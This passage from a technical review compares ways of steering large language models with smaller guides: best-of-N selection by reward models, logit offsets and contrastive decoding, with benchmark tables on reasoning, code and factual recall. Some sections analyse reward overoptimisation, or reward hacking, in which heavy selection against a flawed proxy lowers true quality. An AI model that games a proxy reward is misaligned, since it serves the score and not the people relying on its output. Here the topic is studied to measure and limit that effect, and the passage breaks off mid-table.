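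The planted flaw does limited harm however many samples the target model draws, because the guide's favourite is the worst summary in the top 5%, which still beats 95% of the pool. If the guide still ranks all the reversed summaries above the rest, the average percentile of the chosen summary peaks at about 96.3 when N, the number of samples, is near 50, and then falls towards 95 as N grows. The experiment confirms that a flaw at the top of the scale is enough to cause a decline, but it can't show how often trained guides have such a flaw.

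Khalaf and colleagues trained guides of 44M parameters to choose among answers from a 1.4B model, about thirty times their size. The gold reward was AlpacaRM, an established reward model trained on human preferences. They varied the number of labelled pairs from 10,000 to 80,000, used either clean labels or labels with 25% random noise, and repeated each combination with four random seeds. Each of the resulting 32 guides scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

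Some curves of gold reward against N rose and then fell, as expected. In others, gold reward fell from the start, so the best N was 1 and using the guide made results worse. In a few, gold reward fell or stayed flat over small and medium values of N, then rose suddenly at large ones. The examples of this late recovery come from guides trained on noisy labels, and Khalaf and colleagues leave its cause for future work. A developer who stopped increasing N at the first sign of decline would miss the recovery, but generating thousands of samples in the hope of one would probably waste compute.

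The rise and fall in gold reward was more pronounced with noisy labels and, according to the paper, with less training data. Khalaf and colleagues count a curve as reward hacking only if it rises before it falls, and they suggest that with more training data the errors may show up early, so gold reward declines immediately. Such a guide has no "hacking threshold" above one sample, but it is hardly better than one whose gold reward rises first, so the height of the peak matters more than whether the curve has one.

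This test was also easier for the guides than most steering would be, because they learned from pairs of answers written by the same 1.4B model whose answers they later ranked. A guide reused on a new target model doesn't have this advantage.

Huang and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they did not need a gold model. They generated about 20,000 answers per question, repeatedly drew subsets of N answers, and checked whether the guide's top-ranked answer in each subset was correct. With a 1.4B guide called OASST, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as N grew, while the guide's scores for its top-ranked answers kept rising.

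The table shows the percentage change in accuracy with N = 8,192 and Phi-3-Mini (3.8B parameters) as the target model. MMLU here means college mathematics and chemistry questions, and MATH is a set of harder mathematics problems.

| Guide | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-based (2B) | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-based (3B) | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
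| ArmoRM (8B) | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

The smallest guide made GSM8K accuracy worse than no selection. Its MMLU result has a standard error of 5.5, so it could be chance. But the 3B guide, which is also smaller than the target, gave large gains on all three sets even after selection from 8,192 answers, and it did much better than the 8B guide on MATH. These guides differ in training data and underlying model as well as size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size, whereas Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments did. It does show that a guide smaller than the target can improve accuracy, at least when the task is to recognise correct answers among complete ones.

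The same experiment tested InferenceTimePessimism, the method from Huang and colleagues that limits the influence of very high scores. With OASST on GSM8K, it turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, which is within the margin of error of zero, so it prevented the harm from a bad guide but didn't clearly improve accuracy. With the two largest guides, it made almost no difference on GSM8K. Its advantage over best-of-N may also be overstated, because the researchers picked the best setting for InferenceTimePessimism but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N, well past the peak for a weak guide. Using a smaller, well-chosen N would have made the comparison fairer.

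### When the guide's own training goes wrong

All the best-of-N sweeps from 2025 used explicit guides, meaning models trained to output a score. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared explicit guides with implicit rewards in one system, which adjusts the target model's logits at each token to balance two goals, such as being helpful and being funny. The explicit guide is a network trained to predict a finished answer's reward from the part written so far. The guides weren't chosen to be weaker than the target, so the comparison is about the kind of signal, not model size.

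The researchers grade the output with each goal's reward function and summarise the results as a hypervolume, which is the area of reward combinations that the system can match or beat as the user shifts the balance between the two goals. A larger hypervolume is better, but values are comparable only within a column. "Merged" means that the researchers averaged the two goals' guides into one, which saves computation.

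| | Helpful and humorous | Helpful and harmless | Good and faithful summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 9.46 | 6.87 | 2.56 |
| Implicit | 9.65 | 7.12 | 2.64 |
| Explicit | 10.95 | 7.18 | 2.58 |
| Implicit, merged | 9.65 | 7.17 | 2.72 |
| Explicit, merged | 10.09 | 7.04 | 2.50 |

The explicit guide clearly outperformed the implicit guide on humour, improving on the unguided model by 16%, while the implicit guide improved on it by only 2%. Xie and colleagues attribute this to a training failure. Their humour model was unstable and kept drifting too far from its starting point, so they had to stop training early. The tuned half of the pair was therefore a poor approximation of the ideal model, and the difference between the halves was noisy. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because they didn't successfully retrain the humour model and repeat the test.

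Outside humour, the case for explicit guides is weak. The two kinds were nearly equal on harmlessness, and the implicit guide did better on summaries. When guides were merged, the implicit kind did better on both, and the explicit kind made summaries worse than using no guide. The explicit guide's own training was also slowest and least steady for faithfulness. The simplest reading is that either kind of guide is only as good as its training run. A failed run is easier to spot with an explicit guide, because a developer can check the guide's predictions against known rewards. However, explicit guides took an average of 22 GPU-hours each to train, whereas the implicit ones needed no extra training because they used models the researchers had already tuned.

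*Merge and Guide* also reports a small sweep of search strength. On summaries, adding beam search to the merged implicit guide raised the hypervolume from 2.68 to 2.93 at the widest setting, and no setting did worse than no search. The widest search considered only about four candidates at a time, so we can learn little about overoptimisation from this sweep.

Some researchers hope that implicit rewards are inherently safer. In *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026) apply the logit-offset idea to image and video generators. At each step, they add the difference between a small tuned model and its untuned version to the larger model's update. They argue that steering by a reward alone leads to overoptimisation because nothing keeps the output near the original model, whereas the small model was tuned under a KL penalty, so the offset already reflects that constraint.

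This argument is weaker than it seems. The penalty kept the small tuned model near its own starting point, but it doesn't directly limit how far the pair can move a different, larger model. The method's strength setting can also push the effect beyond what the small model learned, which weakens the restraint further. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained their summarisation models with a KL penalty too, and those models still became overoptimised.

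### Errors in the gold reward

A gold reward is defined as the true reward, but it can differ from human judgement. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, the sentiment classifier matched human labels 93% of the time on held-out data, but the summary model matched them only 74% of the time. Some of that gap probably reflects disagreement between people. Even so, "nearly matching direct fine-tuning" on summaries means nearly matching it when scored by a 7B model whose preference differs from the human judge's in about one pair out of four.

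One of their printed examples shows what a gold reward can miss. The prompt is the start of a film review, "While I don't consider myself". Under search, the 774M model continues by praising "its own unique style and style of storytelling" in a show, and scores 5.19. The tuned GPT-2's continuation scores 4.54. The directly fine-tuned model writes one bland sentence calling the film very enjoyable and gets the highest score, 5.40. The gold reward measures only positive sentiment, so it does not penalise clumsy repetition or a lack of content.

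The guide learns from the gold model's labels, so it tends to learn the gold model's mistakes. If the gold model overrates long summaries, the guide will probably do the same, and a search for long summaries will raise both scores. The experiment would then count as a success what people would see as overoptimisation. The experiment can also show overoptimisation where people would see none, if the gold model underrates good text that is unlike anything in its training data. Strong selection makes both problems worse because it favours unusual text.

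Grading the output with a second judge helps. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the merged explicit guide's output for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and it still beat an older method that averages tuned models. They acknowledge that GPT-4's preferences differ from those of the reward models used in training. But GPT-4 is also a stand-in for people, and it may share some of the reward models' preferences.

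Huang and colleagues checked answers against a key, which removes the dependence on a gold model but grades only the final answer, so a response that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning scores as correct. They expect that grading whole proofs could change their results, because good proofs are rarer among a model's samples than correct final answers, and a guide's errors do more damage when good answers are rare.

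## Benchmark comparisons of logit offsets: reasoning, code and factual accuracy

A logit offset changes the target model's probabilities at every token, including those the model would have got right unaided, whereas a guide that chooses among finished answers doesn't change their wording. Suppose the target model is choosing between two tokens and gives the right one a logit of 2.0 and the wrong one 1.0, so the right token has a probability of 73%. If the offset adds 1.5 to the wrong token, its logit rises to 2.5 and the right token's probability falls to 38%. At half strength, the offset adds only 0.75, and the right token remains more likely, at 56%.

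The offset raises a wrong token's score if tuning made that token more likely for any reason, such as its place in a common phrase. The larger the right token's lead, the less this matters. With a lead of 5 instead of 1, the same offset lowers the right token's probability only from 99.3% to 97.1%. But small losses add up over a long calculation if the software draws tokens at random. The chance of getting fifty such tokens right in a row falls from 71% to 23%. Under greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most likely token, the right token is still chosen with a lead of 5 but not with a lead of 1.

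Weaker steering does less damage but also makes fewer useful changes. A benchmark score measures the net effect, which varies considerably by task.

### Chat transfers better than arithmetic

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues used the 7B Llama 2 chat model and its untuned version to steer larger untuned models from the same 2023 family. The table gives the results for the 70B target, with greedy decoding and no worked examples in the prompts. AlpacaFarm consists of open-ended instructions, ToxiGen measures how often a model continues hateful prompts with more hateful text, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that tend to draw false answers.

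| | Small tuned model | Target alone | With offset | Target tuned directly | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen, % toxic (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

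The small model was already good at the tasks where steering closed nearly all of the gap. It scored 82.5 on AlpacaFarm and produced no toxic text, so the offset mainly had to transfer a style of answering. Arithmetic depends more on model size. On GSM8K, the directly tuned 70B model scored 28.8 points higher than the small model, but the steered 70B model scored only 9 points higher. Steering captured about 31% of the benefit of the larger model in arithmetic, compared with 70% on AlpacaFarm.

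Steering also recovered a smaller share of the gain from direct tuning when the target model was larger. Moving from a 13B to a 70B target raised the steered GSM8K score from 26.4 to 32.0, while the directly tuned score rose from 32.4 to 51.8. Steering closed 77% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned scores at 13B, but only 53% at 70B.

Some of the shortfall comes from using a chat model as the guide, since it doesn't specialize in mathematics. Liu and colleagues also tried a guide made by tuning the 7B model on 7,500 GSM8K training problems. The steered 70B model then scored 53.9, against 40.6 for the new guide alone and 67.9 for a 70B model tuned on the same problems. Steering closed 76% of the gap between the untuned and tuned 70B models, and about half of the gap between the tuned 7B and tuned 70B models.

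These percentages probably make the method look better than it is, because the starting scores are so low. The untuned models often failed to address the question when the prompt contained no worked examples. In the tests in *Well Begun is Half Done*, a newer untuned model, Llama-3-70B, scored 82.2 on GSM8K with four worked examples. The models differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a score of 9.6 likely reflects a failure to respond in the expected way as much as an inability to do arithmetic. An offset that fixes only the response format could therefore close much of the gap.

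Offsets are good at transferring format. The GSM8K training solutions put the final answer after four hash symbols, and over 99.7% of the steered models' answers did the same, although only the guide had been trained on that format. To do this, the offset had to push very unlikely tokens to the top of the target model's ranking, and an offset that strong can also override a correct token.

Liu and colleagues examined which tokens the offset affects most. In the steered 13B model's equations, the offset raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left of the equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and 0.056 on the right, where it gives the result. They conclude that the offset contributes more to reasoning than to facts. A simpler explanation is that once the left side is written, the target model already assigns the result a probability near 1, which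 leaves less room for an increase. The measurement also covers only the tokens that the steered model chose, whether right or wrong, so it doesn't measure how often the offset displaced a correct one.

### When the small model codes better alone

In three of four coding comparisons, a larger model steered by a 7B guide tuned on code did worse than the guide alone. On short Python functions, the steered 13B model did worse than the guide, and the steered 70B model did only slightly better. On DS-1000, a set of Python problems from StackOverflow, the guide alone scored 53.6, the steered 13B model 42.8 and the steered 70B model 50.6, again counting a problem as solved if any of ten attempts was correct.

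The 70B model tuned directly on code scored 67.6 on DS-1000, 14 points above the 7B one, so larger-scale general training does help with code if the tuning can build on it. Liu and colleagues' suggestion that more general training doesn't help once a model has specialised in a domain therefore needs qualifying. The offset formula instead adds to the guide the difference between two models that had never specialised in code, and this didn't help. That difference reflects what the larger model learned about text in general, and it may contain little information about the next line of a program.

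Results from 2025 are better, at least where the guide contributes a way of reasoning rather than knowledge about code. Zhang and colleagues used a 1.5B guide that was trained to reason at length but was worse at programming than its target, the untuned Qwen2.5-32B. On 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the two together scored 54.1, higher than the guide (36.2) or the target (48.3) alone. Tuning the target directly raised its score to 75.4, so steering achieved only about a fifth of that gain.

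In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) steered a 14B model with a 7B guide. The guide had been trained on code by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct solutions. The steered model's average over three coding tests rose from 62.1 to 66.5, and all three scores improved. However, the comparison omits the guide's own scores, so it doesn't rule out the problem that Liu and colleagues found.

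### Truthful answers and factual knowledge

Steering beat direct tuning on open-ended TruthfulQA. The steered 70B model's answers were truthful 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned Llama 2 chat model. At 13B, the figures were 90.5% and 87.3%. The steered models were slightly less informative, by 1.0 and 1.6 points, but this drop is too small for refusals to explain the 70B gain. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning can erase some of a model's knowledge, whereas steering leaves its weights unchanged.

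If steering had preserved more knowledge, it should also have helped on the multiple-choice version of the test, where a model has to identify the true answer. Instead, the steered 70B model scored 59.2, against 68.3 for the directly tuned one. The words whose probability rose most appeared in phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". These phrases help a model avoid repeating a popular falsehood in an open-ended answer, but they don't help it pick the right option from a list. The gain in truthfulness may therefore come from caution more than from knowledge.

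Trivia questions provide more direct evidence that a steered target model can retain its knowledge. A 70B model steered by a 7B guide tuned on 88,000 TriviaQA examples answered 62.7% of the test questions correctly, nearly matching the 63.1% of a 70B model tuned on the same data. The guide alone scored 55.8%. The steered 13B model scored 55.9%, so the 13B model added almost nothing to the guide's accuracy.

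A guide can also supply facts that the target model lacks. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions about news from after its training data ended. GPT-3.5 scored 54.2% alone and 56.5% when steered by a 7B guide that itself scored 37.2%. The gain was only about 80 questions out of 3,500, even though this was close to a best case for the guide, which they had trained on articles retrieved for the test questions themselves.

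Mitchell and colleagues tested factual accuracy in ordinary answers. They used three families of models, with targets of up to 180B parameters, and two sets of 256 prompts, one of everyday requests and the other of questions about subjects such as science and history. GPT-4 counted the factual errors. On average, combining a small tuned model with a large untuned one gave nearly 70% of the improvement in accuracy that came from replacing the small tuned model with a large tuned one. Helpfulness also improved, but by less. In their example of how this is supposed to work, the prompt asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model favours a place as the answer but not the right one, and the large untuned model supplies the correct city.

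The 70% figure relies heavily on GPT-4's judgment. Mitchell and colleagues had people check 100 answers, roughly half of which contained an error. GPT-4 and the human checkers agreed on whether an answer contained any error only 61% of the time. The researchers then examined 30 of the disagreements and found that GPT-4 was right in 77% of them. That suggests the human checkers were careless, but it doesn't show how often they and GPT-4 agreed on a wrong judgment.

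The same paper gives figures for turning off the large model's reweighting of unlikely tokens. These are all the tokens outside the smallest set whose combined probability under the small tuned model reaches a given threshold.

| Share of probability in the set | Factual errors per answer | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| 95% | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| 90% | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| 80% | 0.348 | 67.0 |

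Mitchell and colleagues describe the filter as a mild improvement, but it improves factual accuracy at only one setting. Over 256 prompts, the best setting would prevent about three errors and the 90% setting would add about thirteen. Differences this small could be chance. A real increase in errors would make sense, because a tighter filter removes the large model's influence from tokens to which the small tuned model gives low probability, including those for correct facts that the small model hasn't learned.

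### Transferring a habit of reasoning

By 2025, researchers were using offsets mainly to transfer long, careful reasoning. They argued that reinforcement learning teaches a model few new facts and mostly makes it more likely to check its work or try another approach. If so, they could train a small model in these habits with little compute, then use offsets to transfer the habits to a larger model with more knowledge.

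Ouyang and colleagues tested the first part of this argument by feeding 50 solutions written by a tuned 32B model, token by token, into the untuned version and checking whether its most likely next token matched the one in the solution. The tokens matched over 95% of the time, and most of the differences involved words that signal a change of approach, such as "instead". This suggests that the offset doesn't need to change much. But a 1,000-token solution could still contain nearly 50 differences, and any one of them could decide whether the answer is right.

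They then steered the untuned Qwen2.5-32B with guides of three sizes. The six mathematics tests range from GSM8K's school problems to AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students.

| | Target alone | 1.5B guide | 7B guide | 14B guide | Target tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.1 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 95.3 | 95.7 |
| MATH500 | 68.6 | 73.7 | 79.0 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5 | 54.7 | 58.4 | 65.2 | 69.6 |
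| OlympiadBench | 33.1 | 36.7 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 44.9 |
| Minerva | 21.0 | 25.1 | 32.0 | 34.2 | 33.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 12.5 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 27.6 |

No score fell, and with the 7B and 14B guides the steered model also beat the guide alone on every test, by 0.6 to 6.5 points. These results are much better than those with Llama 2, although the 14B guide is nearly half the size of its target and would be expensive to train. The 1.5B guide gave the weakest results. Its size may not be the only reason, because the guide was trained with different prompts from those used with the steered model. The paper also reports that the 1.5B guide closed 84.1% of the gap on Minerva, but the scores in the table give about 33%.

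The AIME figures need particular care because the competition has only 30 problems. The target model's score of 3.3 comes from a single greedy run in which it solved one problem, while the steered scores are averages over 32 runs with random sampling.

Ouyang and colleagues warn that a large difference in ability between guide and target may hinder the transfer. Their 7B guide closed more of the gap for a 14B target than for the 32B one on five of the six tests. The steered 32B model still scored higher than the steered 14B model on all six, but its extra size helped much less than it would have after direct tuning. The transfer was also uneven with Llama models, where an 8B guide raised a 70B target from 56.1 to 82.2 on GSM8K but only from 5.9 to 7.1 on OlympiadBench.

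Zhang and colleagues steered a 32B model with a 1.5B guide that had learned to reason from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The steered model beat both the guide and the unsteered model on all six tests. Its gain over the better of the two ranged from 0.3 points on the 2025 AIME problems to 7.8 on difficult MATH problems. On doctoral-level science questions, the guide scored 28.9, the unsteered model 36.9 and the steered model 41.8, which would be hard to explain if the guide were passing on knowledge.

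Most of that gain seems to come from making the target reason at length, which it doesn't normally do. When Zhang and colleagues steered a 32B model that already reasoned at length, using a small guide trained further with reinforcement learning, its 2024 AIME score rose only from 45.8 to 47.5. With eight attempts at each of 30 problems, this is four more correct answers out of 240. They got much higher scores when they used a 7B guide on the original target, such as 35.8 instead of 22.5 on the same competition. But they don't report the 7B guide's scores alone, so the large model's contribution is unclear.

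### Losses in visual reasoning

*ProxyThinker* (Xiao, Koo and colleagues, 2025) applies the offset to models that answer questions about images. It reports consistent gains on every test except MMMU, which covers many academic subjects and depends heavily on knowledge, but its results for a 72B target include three losses on other tests. In the table, the first three tests involve mathematics with diagrams, R1-Bench covers reasoning in several subjects, and the models named in the middle rows are 7B guides.

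| | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | MMMU | R1-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72B target alone | 74.8 | 55.1 | 38.1 | 68.0 | 52.0 |
| OpenVLThinker | 77.8 | 56.4 | 36.2 | 69.5 | 50.4 |
| ThinkLite | 78.7 | 57.2 | 40.4 | 69.0 | 50.2 |
| VL-Rethinker | 78.1 | 58.6 | 39.5 | 68.5 | 54.4 |
| 72B model tuned directly | 80.3 | 61.7 | 43.9 | 68.8 | 57.9 |

The losses are small. On R1-Bench they amount to about 15 of 942 questions, which could be chance, but so could gains of that size. On MathVision, OpenVLThinker scores 25.3, only 0.2 above its untuned version, but as a guide it raised a 32B target from 38.4 to 40.8. Xiao and colleagues reason that a guide this weak can't have supplied the answers, so it must have supplied a better way of reasoning. But the same guide lowered the 72B target by 1.9 points. This is a bigger problem for the theory than the small losses, because a generally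 useful way of reasoning should have helped the larger model too.

Steering made little difference on MMMU. The 32B target fell from 67.5 to 67.1 with each of the three guides, while a 32B model tuned directly scored 65.6. This is some evidence that steering harms knowledge less than direct tuning does. It is stronger evidence than the open-ended TruthfulQA result, because cautious answers don't raise MMMU scores.

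A smaller experiment shows a clearer loss. Xiao and colleagues trained 2B guide models on questions about space and distance and used them to steer a 7B target model. With a guide trained by reinforcement learning, the overall score rose from 62.7 to 66.3, but accuracy on questions about objects' relative positions fell from 80.0 to 77.2. With a guide trained to imitate example answers, accuracy on those questions fell to 73.4 and the overall score did not improve.

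The training data may be partly responsible for the drop in accuracy on relative position. Training the 7B model directly to imitate the same example answers also lowered its accuracy there, to 78.0. The guides were weak at this task, scoring only 67.7 and 70.8, but their weakness does not seem enough to explain the drop. The first guide was also 8.5 points worse than the target at judging depth, yet it improved the target by 7.9 points on that task.

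Their tests of steering strength follow the pattern of the opening example. On two of the mathematics tests with the 32B target, strengths from 0.1 to 1.0 generally gave higher accuracy than no steering, but as strength approached 1.5, accuracy fell towards that of the small guide alone. The usual setting was 0.5. The best setting for one guide would have added 1.1 points on MathVision and 2.1 on MathVerse, but that setting was chosen using the test questions themselves, so a developer shouldn't expect the same improvement on new questions.

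Steering can also raise the score for a single attempt while making repeated attempts less useful. On a subset of MathVision, the steered 32B model did best with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts grew, the unsteered target solved more problems at least once. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on AIME problems, where the steered model's lead grew with more attempts. The difference may come from how the guides were trained. Reinforcement learning tends to focus a model on solutions it could already find, and a guide trained that way may narrow the target's range too. The guide in the AIME experiment had learned from a much stronger model, so it could introduce new kinds of solution to the target.

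### How steered reasoning breaks down

Zhang and colleagues examine several failed solutions in detail. In one problem, two players take turns removing one or four counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The task is to find how many starting piles of up to 2,024 counters let the second player force a win. The steered model correctly worked out that a player facing 21 counters can win, but then listed 21 among the losing positions. This error broke a pattern that repeats every five counters and would have given the answer. The model abandoned the pattern and checked the piles one by one until it ran out of space.

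In another case, the model made a wrong assumption about a number puzzle and derived from it that 18 equals 9. It identified the contradiction, but reread the question and rechecked the example instead of dropping the assumption. In a geometry problem, it missed the idea needed to solve it and repeated the same derivation for over 1,000 tokens before guessing.

The researchers attribute these failures to the guide, which keeps steering toward more reasoning even when the target model can't add anything useful. A token such as "Wait" helps only if a better idea follows it. This explanation is plausible, but they don't count how often these failures happen or rerun the problems with weaker steering. They suggest weakening the steering when the text starts to repeat itself, but leave that for future work.

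Further training can also make a guide worse at steering, even when it makes the guide better at solving problems. Zhang and colleagues retrained their guide in several ways and measured the steered model's accuracy on AMC 2023, where the target alone scores 57.2. Each "pair" in the table is a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, and the guide learns to favour the correct one.

| Extra training for the guide | Steered accuracy |
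|---|---|
| None | 62.2 |
| Pairs of both kinds below | 63.7 |
| Pairs where the guide was right and the target wrong | 57.2 |
| Pairs where the target was right and the guide wrong | 51.9 |
| Imitating the guide's own correct solutions | 55.6 |
| Imitating the target's correct solutions | 44.7 |

Both kinds of imitation raised the guide's own test score, but steering the target with it then gave worse results than not steering at all. A developer who chose a guide by its own score would therefore have picked the wrong one here. Imitating the target's short solutions probably weakened the guide's tendency to reason at length, which had made it useful for steering.

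Even the best version raised the score on this test by only 1.5 points. All of its extra training had been in mathematics, and on code it scored 52.4, compared with 54.1 for the original guide.

### Letting the small model write only the opening

One way to limit the damage is to stop steering early. In *Well Begun is Half Done*, a 3B model tuned for helpful and harmless answers drafts up to 512 tokens. The target model scores the draft and continues alone from the first point where its average probability for the text is high enough. The default threshold is 0.8 over six tokens.

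This improved the style of the answers without lowering scores in mathematics or code. With Llama-3-70B as the target, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended instructions, rose from 2.5% to 20.1%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics test, stayed at 82.2%, and the model solved three more of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. Two other targets did slightly better on both GSM8K and HumanEval. The tuning had made the small model worse at mathematics and code, but these losses did not carry over to the targets.

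This may be because the small model writes so little. In most mathematics problems, the target model takes over near the start and produces nearly all of the solution with its own reasoning. The researchers instead credit the target's unchanged weights, but that explanation is less likely because a logit offset doesn't change the weights either. Steering throughout the answer can do far more harm. In the same tests, ARGS, which uses a reward model to score candidate tokens at every step, cut Llama-3-70B's score for multi-turn conversation from 5.25 to 2.22.

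The early handover also limits what the small model can contribute. When the researchers paired their 3B model with the weaker Gemma-2-2B, the 2B model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 33.6% to 39.1%. The 3B model alone scored 77.3%, about twice the pair's score.

The handover test measures how predictable the text is to a model that has already read everything before it, not whether the draft is correct. A wrong first step could therefore make the next few tokens easier to predict and trigger the handover, and the target model would then continue from the mistake. *Well Begun is Half Done* advises against using a very weak model for the draft, but a capable model's fluent mistake might be harder for this test to catch than obvious nonsense.

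## Benchmark comparisons of contrastive decoding: gains in reasoning, losses in recall

Contrastive decoding, unlike a logit offset, uses the small model as an example of what to avoid. It subtracts the scores of this "weak model", usually the smallest in the target model's family, from the target model's scores. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which introduced the method for open-ended writing, uses the smallest model because the weak model needs to show the faults that the target model also has, such as repetition. Subtracting the scores of an even cruder model, based on counts of short word sequences, gave worse text because that model made too many mistakes of its own. The subtraction lowers the scores of shared faults, but also of anything the weak model has learned correctly.

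### Masking, then subtracting

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put the method in a form that later studies also use. It has two steps at each token:

1. Discard every token whose probability under the target model is less than a fraction α of the probability of its likeliest token. They set α to 0.1.
2. Score the remaining tokens by

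$$s(v) = (1+\beta)\,s_{\text{target}}(v) - \beta\,s_{\text{weak}}(v)$$

This is the offset formula with the target model in place of the tuned small model, since it adds β times the difference between the target's logit and the weak model's. In terms of probabilities,

$$p(v) \propto p_{\text{target}}(v)\left[\frac{p_{\text{target}}(v)}{p_{\text{weak}}(v)}\right]^{\beta}$$

At β = 0, the weak model has no effect. As β grows, the ratio in brackets matters more relative to the target's own predictions.

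Suppose the target model assigns a probability of 60% to token A, 20% to token B, and less than 6% to every other token, so the mask removes all tokens except A and B. The weak model also assigns 60% to A, but only 2% to B.

| β | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 63% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 51% |
| 1 | 23% | 77% |

Contrastive decoding corrects a mistake when it replaces a phrase copied uselessly from the question with the start of a real solution, but it introduces one when it replaces a well-known fact with a rarer wrong answer. The calculation is the same in both cases because the formula includes only the two models' probabilities and does not include which token is correct.

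The mask limits the damage by removing tokens less than a tenth as likely as the target's first choice. If that choice has a probability above about 91%, the mask removes every other token, so the contrast cannot overturn it at any value of β.

### Contrast as a guess about a larger model

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, use the term "obvious blindness" for cases where contrastive decoding misses an obvious answer because both models rate it highly. In their example, the clues in a question point to bees. Both models rate "Bees" highly, but only the larger one also gives some weight to "Invertebrates". Subtracting the smaller model's scores makes "Invertebrates" the top answer, which isn't fully right because many invertebrates can't fly.

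Their explanation is that contrastive decoding extrapolates. Suppose each token's logit changes in a straight line as the logarithm of model size increases. The formula above then gives exactly the logits of a larger, imaginary model, whose size is

$$N_{\text{target}}\left(\frac{N_{\text{target}}}{N_{\text{weak}}}\right)^{\beta}$$

With a 65B target and a 1.5B weak model, the extrapolation corresponds to a model of about 170B parameters at β = 0.25, 430B at β = 0.5 and 2.8 trillion at β = 1. A straight line is a reasonable guess over a short distance, but over a long one it fails for answers like "Invertebrates", whose logit rises from the small model to the large one though it wouldn't keep rising at the same rate. This would also explain why the best β differs between tasks.

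Chang and colleagues tested a remedy that fits a curve through the probabilities from several models of different sizes, then fine-tunes the weak model so that subtracting its logits reproduces the curve. On two tests of predicting the right word or answer, this gave a 6.9B model lower perplexity (it assigned the correct text higher probability) than an ordinary 12B model from the same family. The improvement over plain contrastive decoding was especially large where the plain method made more mistakes on easier tasks, which supports the diagnosis. However, the remedy requires a family of models and a training run, and the experiments only used target models with up to 6.9B parameters.

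### Gains in reasoning with the first Llama models

O'Brien and Lewis used untuned Llama models from early 2023 as targets. The weak model had 1.5B parameters and was trained on the same data. Each prompt contained eight examples with their reasoning. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| β | 7B target | 13B target | 30B target | 65B target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7 | 17.0 | 35.2 | 51.0 |
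| 0.25 | 11.5 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 57.7 |
| 0.5 | 13.6 | 22.9 | 43.4 | 56.8 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 42.0 | 44.6 |

The 65B model gained 6.7 points at β = 0.25 and lost 6.4 at β = 1. The smaller targets lost much less from a high β, and none fell below its starting score. The extrapolation account predicts this, because at β = 1 the 7B target approximates a model of only about 33B. The score of 57.7 is the best of several settings tested on the same problems, but the default β of 0.5 did nearly as well.

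When the researchers sampled 20 solutions and took the most common answer, contrast still raised the 65B target's accuracy from 68.0 to 74.0. They estimate that contrast adds 3.25% to the computation, far less than drawing one extra solution. That figure depends on the size gap between the models, and it counts arithmetic operations, not time. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, timed an 8B Llama target with a 1B weak model and found that the target alone ran about 1.3 times as fast as the two models together.

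Contrastive decoding didn't improve every mathematics result. On MATH, the harder set, the 65B model's score fell from 10.6 to 10.3, and on GSM8K there was no consistent gain when the examples in the prompt showed only answers. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the method amplifies what the target model has learned better than the weak model has, so it can't help where neither has learned much.

Using a better weak model did not help either. With a fully trained 7B model as the weak model, the 65B target scored 49.9, slightly below its 51.0 without contrast. Copies of the same 7B model saved 10% and 23% of the way through training gave scores of 57.0 and 56.8, so the difference comes from how much the weak model has learned, not how many parameters it has. The drop from 51.0 to 49.9 is only about 15 problems out of 1,319, so it is safer to say that the fully trained model removed the gain than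 that it did harm.

### Losses on questions the weak model can answer

If contrast penalises knowledge that both models share, accuracy should fall most on easy questions. Some of the multiple-choice results fit this. On ARC, a set of easy and hard school science questions, raising β from 0 to 1 lifted the 65B model's score on the hard questions from 56.1 to 59.7 but lowered its score on the easy ones from 79.1 to 76.9. At β = 0.5, its score on the hard questions rose by nearly as much, while its score on the easy ones fell by only 0.1. On CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday facts, scores at β = 0.5 fell by between 1.9 and 3.6 points for the targets from 7B to 30B and by 0.4 for the 65B target.

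O'Brien and Lewis also ran two tests of factual recall without any written reasoning, using the settings they had chosen for reasoning.

| | Without contrast | With contrast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
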